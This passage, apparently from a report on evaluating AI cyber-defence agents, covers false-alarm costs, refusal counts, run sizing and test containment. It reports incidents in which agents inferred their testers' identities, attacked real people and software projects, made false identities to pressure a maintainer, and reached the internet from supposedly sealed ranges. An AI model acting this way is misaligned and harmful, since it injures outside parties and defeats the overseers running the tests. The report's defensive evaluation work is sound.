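| Benign activity | 60 simulated users; three administrators who create accounts and install software |
| Cost of false alarms | 1 point per needless isolation, 12 per compromised machine; both counts published |

With the two counts, readers can apply their own costs for false alarms. Suppose agent A loses two machines and makes 28 needless isolations, while agent B loses four machines and makes four. If a lost machine costs c and a needless isolation costs w, A is better when

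2c + 28w < 4c + 4w, or w < c/12.

The two agents tie exactly at the costs in the table. A hospital that can't spare its machines would probably prefer B, and an organisation that can easily do without a few laptops might prefer A.

Kassianik and colleagues' report on their Splunk competition tests is a good model. They list every tool with its price and its limit per question, such as five web searches and three lookups in a database of malicious files. They say that the agents knew about these limits but not about the $2.10 cap on spending. They also acknowledge that supplying context from earlier questions made the task closer to follow-up analysis than to investigating an incident from the start. Their cost figures leave out the Splunk servers and analysts' time reviewing the answers, so a SOC would pay more.

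They also count refusals, as many evaluators could usefully do. In a companion test with offensive puzzles, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored 0%. Without the refusal count, a reader might conclude that the model couldn't solve the puzzles. It also refused in 5 of 93 attempts at the defensive questions. A defending agent that stops when it meets real attack code has a serious weakness that better logs won't fix.

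The report should describe what the agent could reach, which may be more than the designer intended. In April 2026 AISI reported on an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes (sealed-off test environments). Although AISI had taken countermeasures beforehand, the agent discovered which organisation was running the test, deduced who one of the human operators was, and pieced together when some of the institute's research had taken place. A defending agent that can learn this much about its surroundings may also work out that it is in a test.

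### Expense and repeatability

Several views multiply the number of runs. To estimate the difference between two views to within m machines, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs roughly

n = 1.96² × 2σ²(1 − ρ) / m²

runs per view. Here σ is the standard deviation of the losses between runs, and ρ is the correlation between the losses when both views face the same attack. Suppose σ is 3 machines and m is 1. With unrelated attacks (ρ = 0), the formula gives 70 runs per view, or 350 for five views. If the evaluator uses the same set of attacks for every view and this raises ρ to 0.75, 18 runs per view are enough, or 90 in total.

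At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 on Zero Energy, the attacker alone would cost $58,800 in the larger design and $15,120 in the smaller one. The saving depends on how similar the attacks stay. A scripted attacker repeats nearly the same attack, whereas a language model may take another route as soon as the defender acts differently.

MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's view that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", because a model with a small budget can seem less capable than it is. That warning may apply less to defenders. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled the spending cap for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 per question, its score on the Splunk questions rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. For a model like that, the evaluator would probably learn more by testing another view than by allowing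 a longer run. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that repeats each test only until the estimate is precise enough.

The more realistic a test is, the harder it is to repeat exactly. Saved virtual machines start every run from the same state, but a commercial detection product may change within days, as Microsoft Defender did in Horizon3.ai's lab. An evaluator can test every defender view each day so that an update affects them all equally.

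Reinforcement-learning agents add another source of chance, because two training runs with identical settings can produce different agents. Hicks and colleagues recommend several independent training runs with different random seeds, and note that cyber defence research often fails to analyse this variation properly. They also advise against relying on the average reward, because the agent has learned to maximise it. A record of which machines the agent lost and where it intervened is better evidence of whether it is defending the network.

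### Realism and containment

The internet is part of a realistic test for both sides. An attacker downloads tools from it, and a defending agent may need it to look up a suspicious address. But an agent with internet access can also reach people who never agreed to take part.

This happened at AISI in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff were comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. They had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure a maintainer,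 who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI was itself in the position of a defender with a limited view. The agents' actions began on 25 July, but staff did not notice until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Nobody had built monitoring to watch the test while it ran. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

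AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and stopped providing internet access by default, so staff now have to justify it. It also added monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run. By October it could resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Some testers argue against removing internet access entirely. CyberScoop quotes Irregular as saying that without controlled access "threat scenarios lose fidelity", since real attackers use the internet. However, models reached outside systems during Irregular's own tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access in pre-release tests.

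Evaluators can keep some realism without giving the agent open internet access. Kassianik and colleagues stored the answers to website ownership lookups to avoid paying for the same request twice. An evaluator could store such answers before the test and serve them on a sealed network. The agent would then have most of the outside information an analyst has. If it asks about an address that isn't in the store, the reply should be "unavailable", because the agent could take an empty result to mean the address is harmless.

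A simulated outside world can also expose dangerous behaviour safely. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

In separate incidents in 2026, Claude models reached real systems from test networks that were supposed to be sealed, because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had noticed. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have exposed the problem sooner. It added that Claude might have behaved differently if it had been told in its instructions that it had internet access. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that CISA and the National Security Agency have since led the US government's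 most detailed guidance on securing such test environments, though the guidance is voluntary.

Safety monitoring can also complicate the score. If the evaluator's monitor blocks an attacking agent that tries to leave the range, the attacker may fail for a reason unrelated to the defending agent. The evaluator should log these blocks separately and exclude or repeat the affected runs. Similarly, the evaluator has to credit a commercial product's own blocks to the product rather than to the defending agent.

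### Checks on live systems

Even a carefully built range will lack some facts about a real organisation. The UK government therefore tried AI models on its own software. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from June 2026, describes weekly sessions in which staff from nine government organisations used models to search public government code for weaknesses. They made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model use, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time.

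The weaknesses were real, and some could have let an attacker run commands or bypass a login. Staff fixed all the critical ones. The trial is evidence that models can help prevent attacks. But it had no intruder and no logs to search, so it provides little evidence about whether models would notice an attack.

The trial does show why context matters on real systems. Some findings were weaknesses that staff knew about and had guarded against in another way. In one case, an agent lowered the severity of a finding after confirming that a backup mechanism existed. Similarly, in AISI's test with its staging copy, a model that read only the source code produced the most "high" and "critical" reports, but an experienced engineer judged many of them less serious than reported, or impossible to exploit. Agents that could probe the running system found a working five-step route to other users' data,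 and one model did so for less than £150.

For a defending agent, the closest equivalent is to connect it to an organisation's live telemetry without letting it act. When the agent recommends isolating a machine, staff record whether they agree. After a month, the organisation knows how many needless interruptions the agent would have caused at real alert volumes and with the gaps and delays in its own telemetry. It still doesn't know how many intruders the agent missed, because nobody has a full record of the intrusions on a live network. A red team working in secret can provide that record for its own attack, and the evaluator can then trace each of the team's steps through the logs, the alerts and the agent's recommendations.
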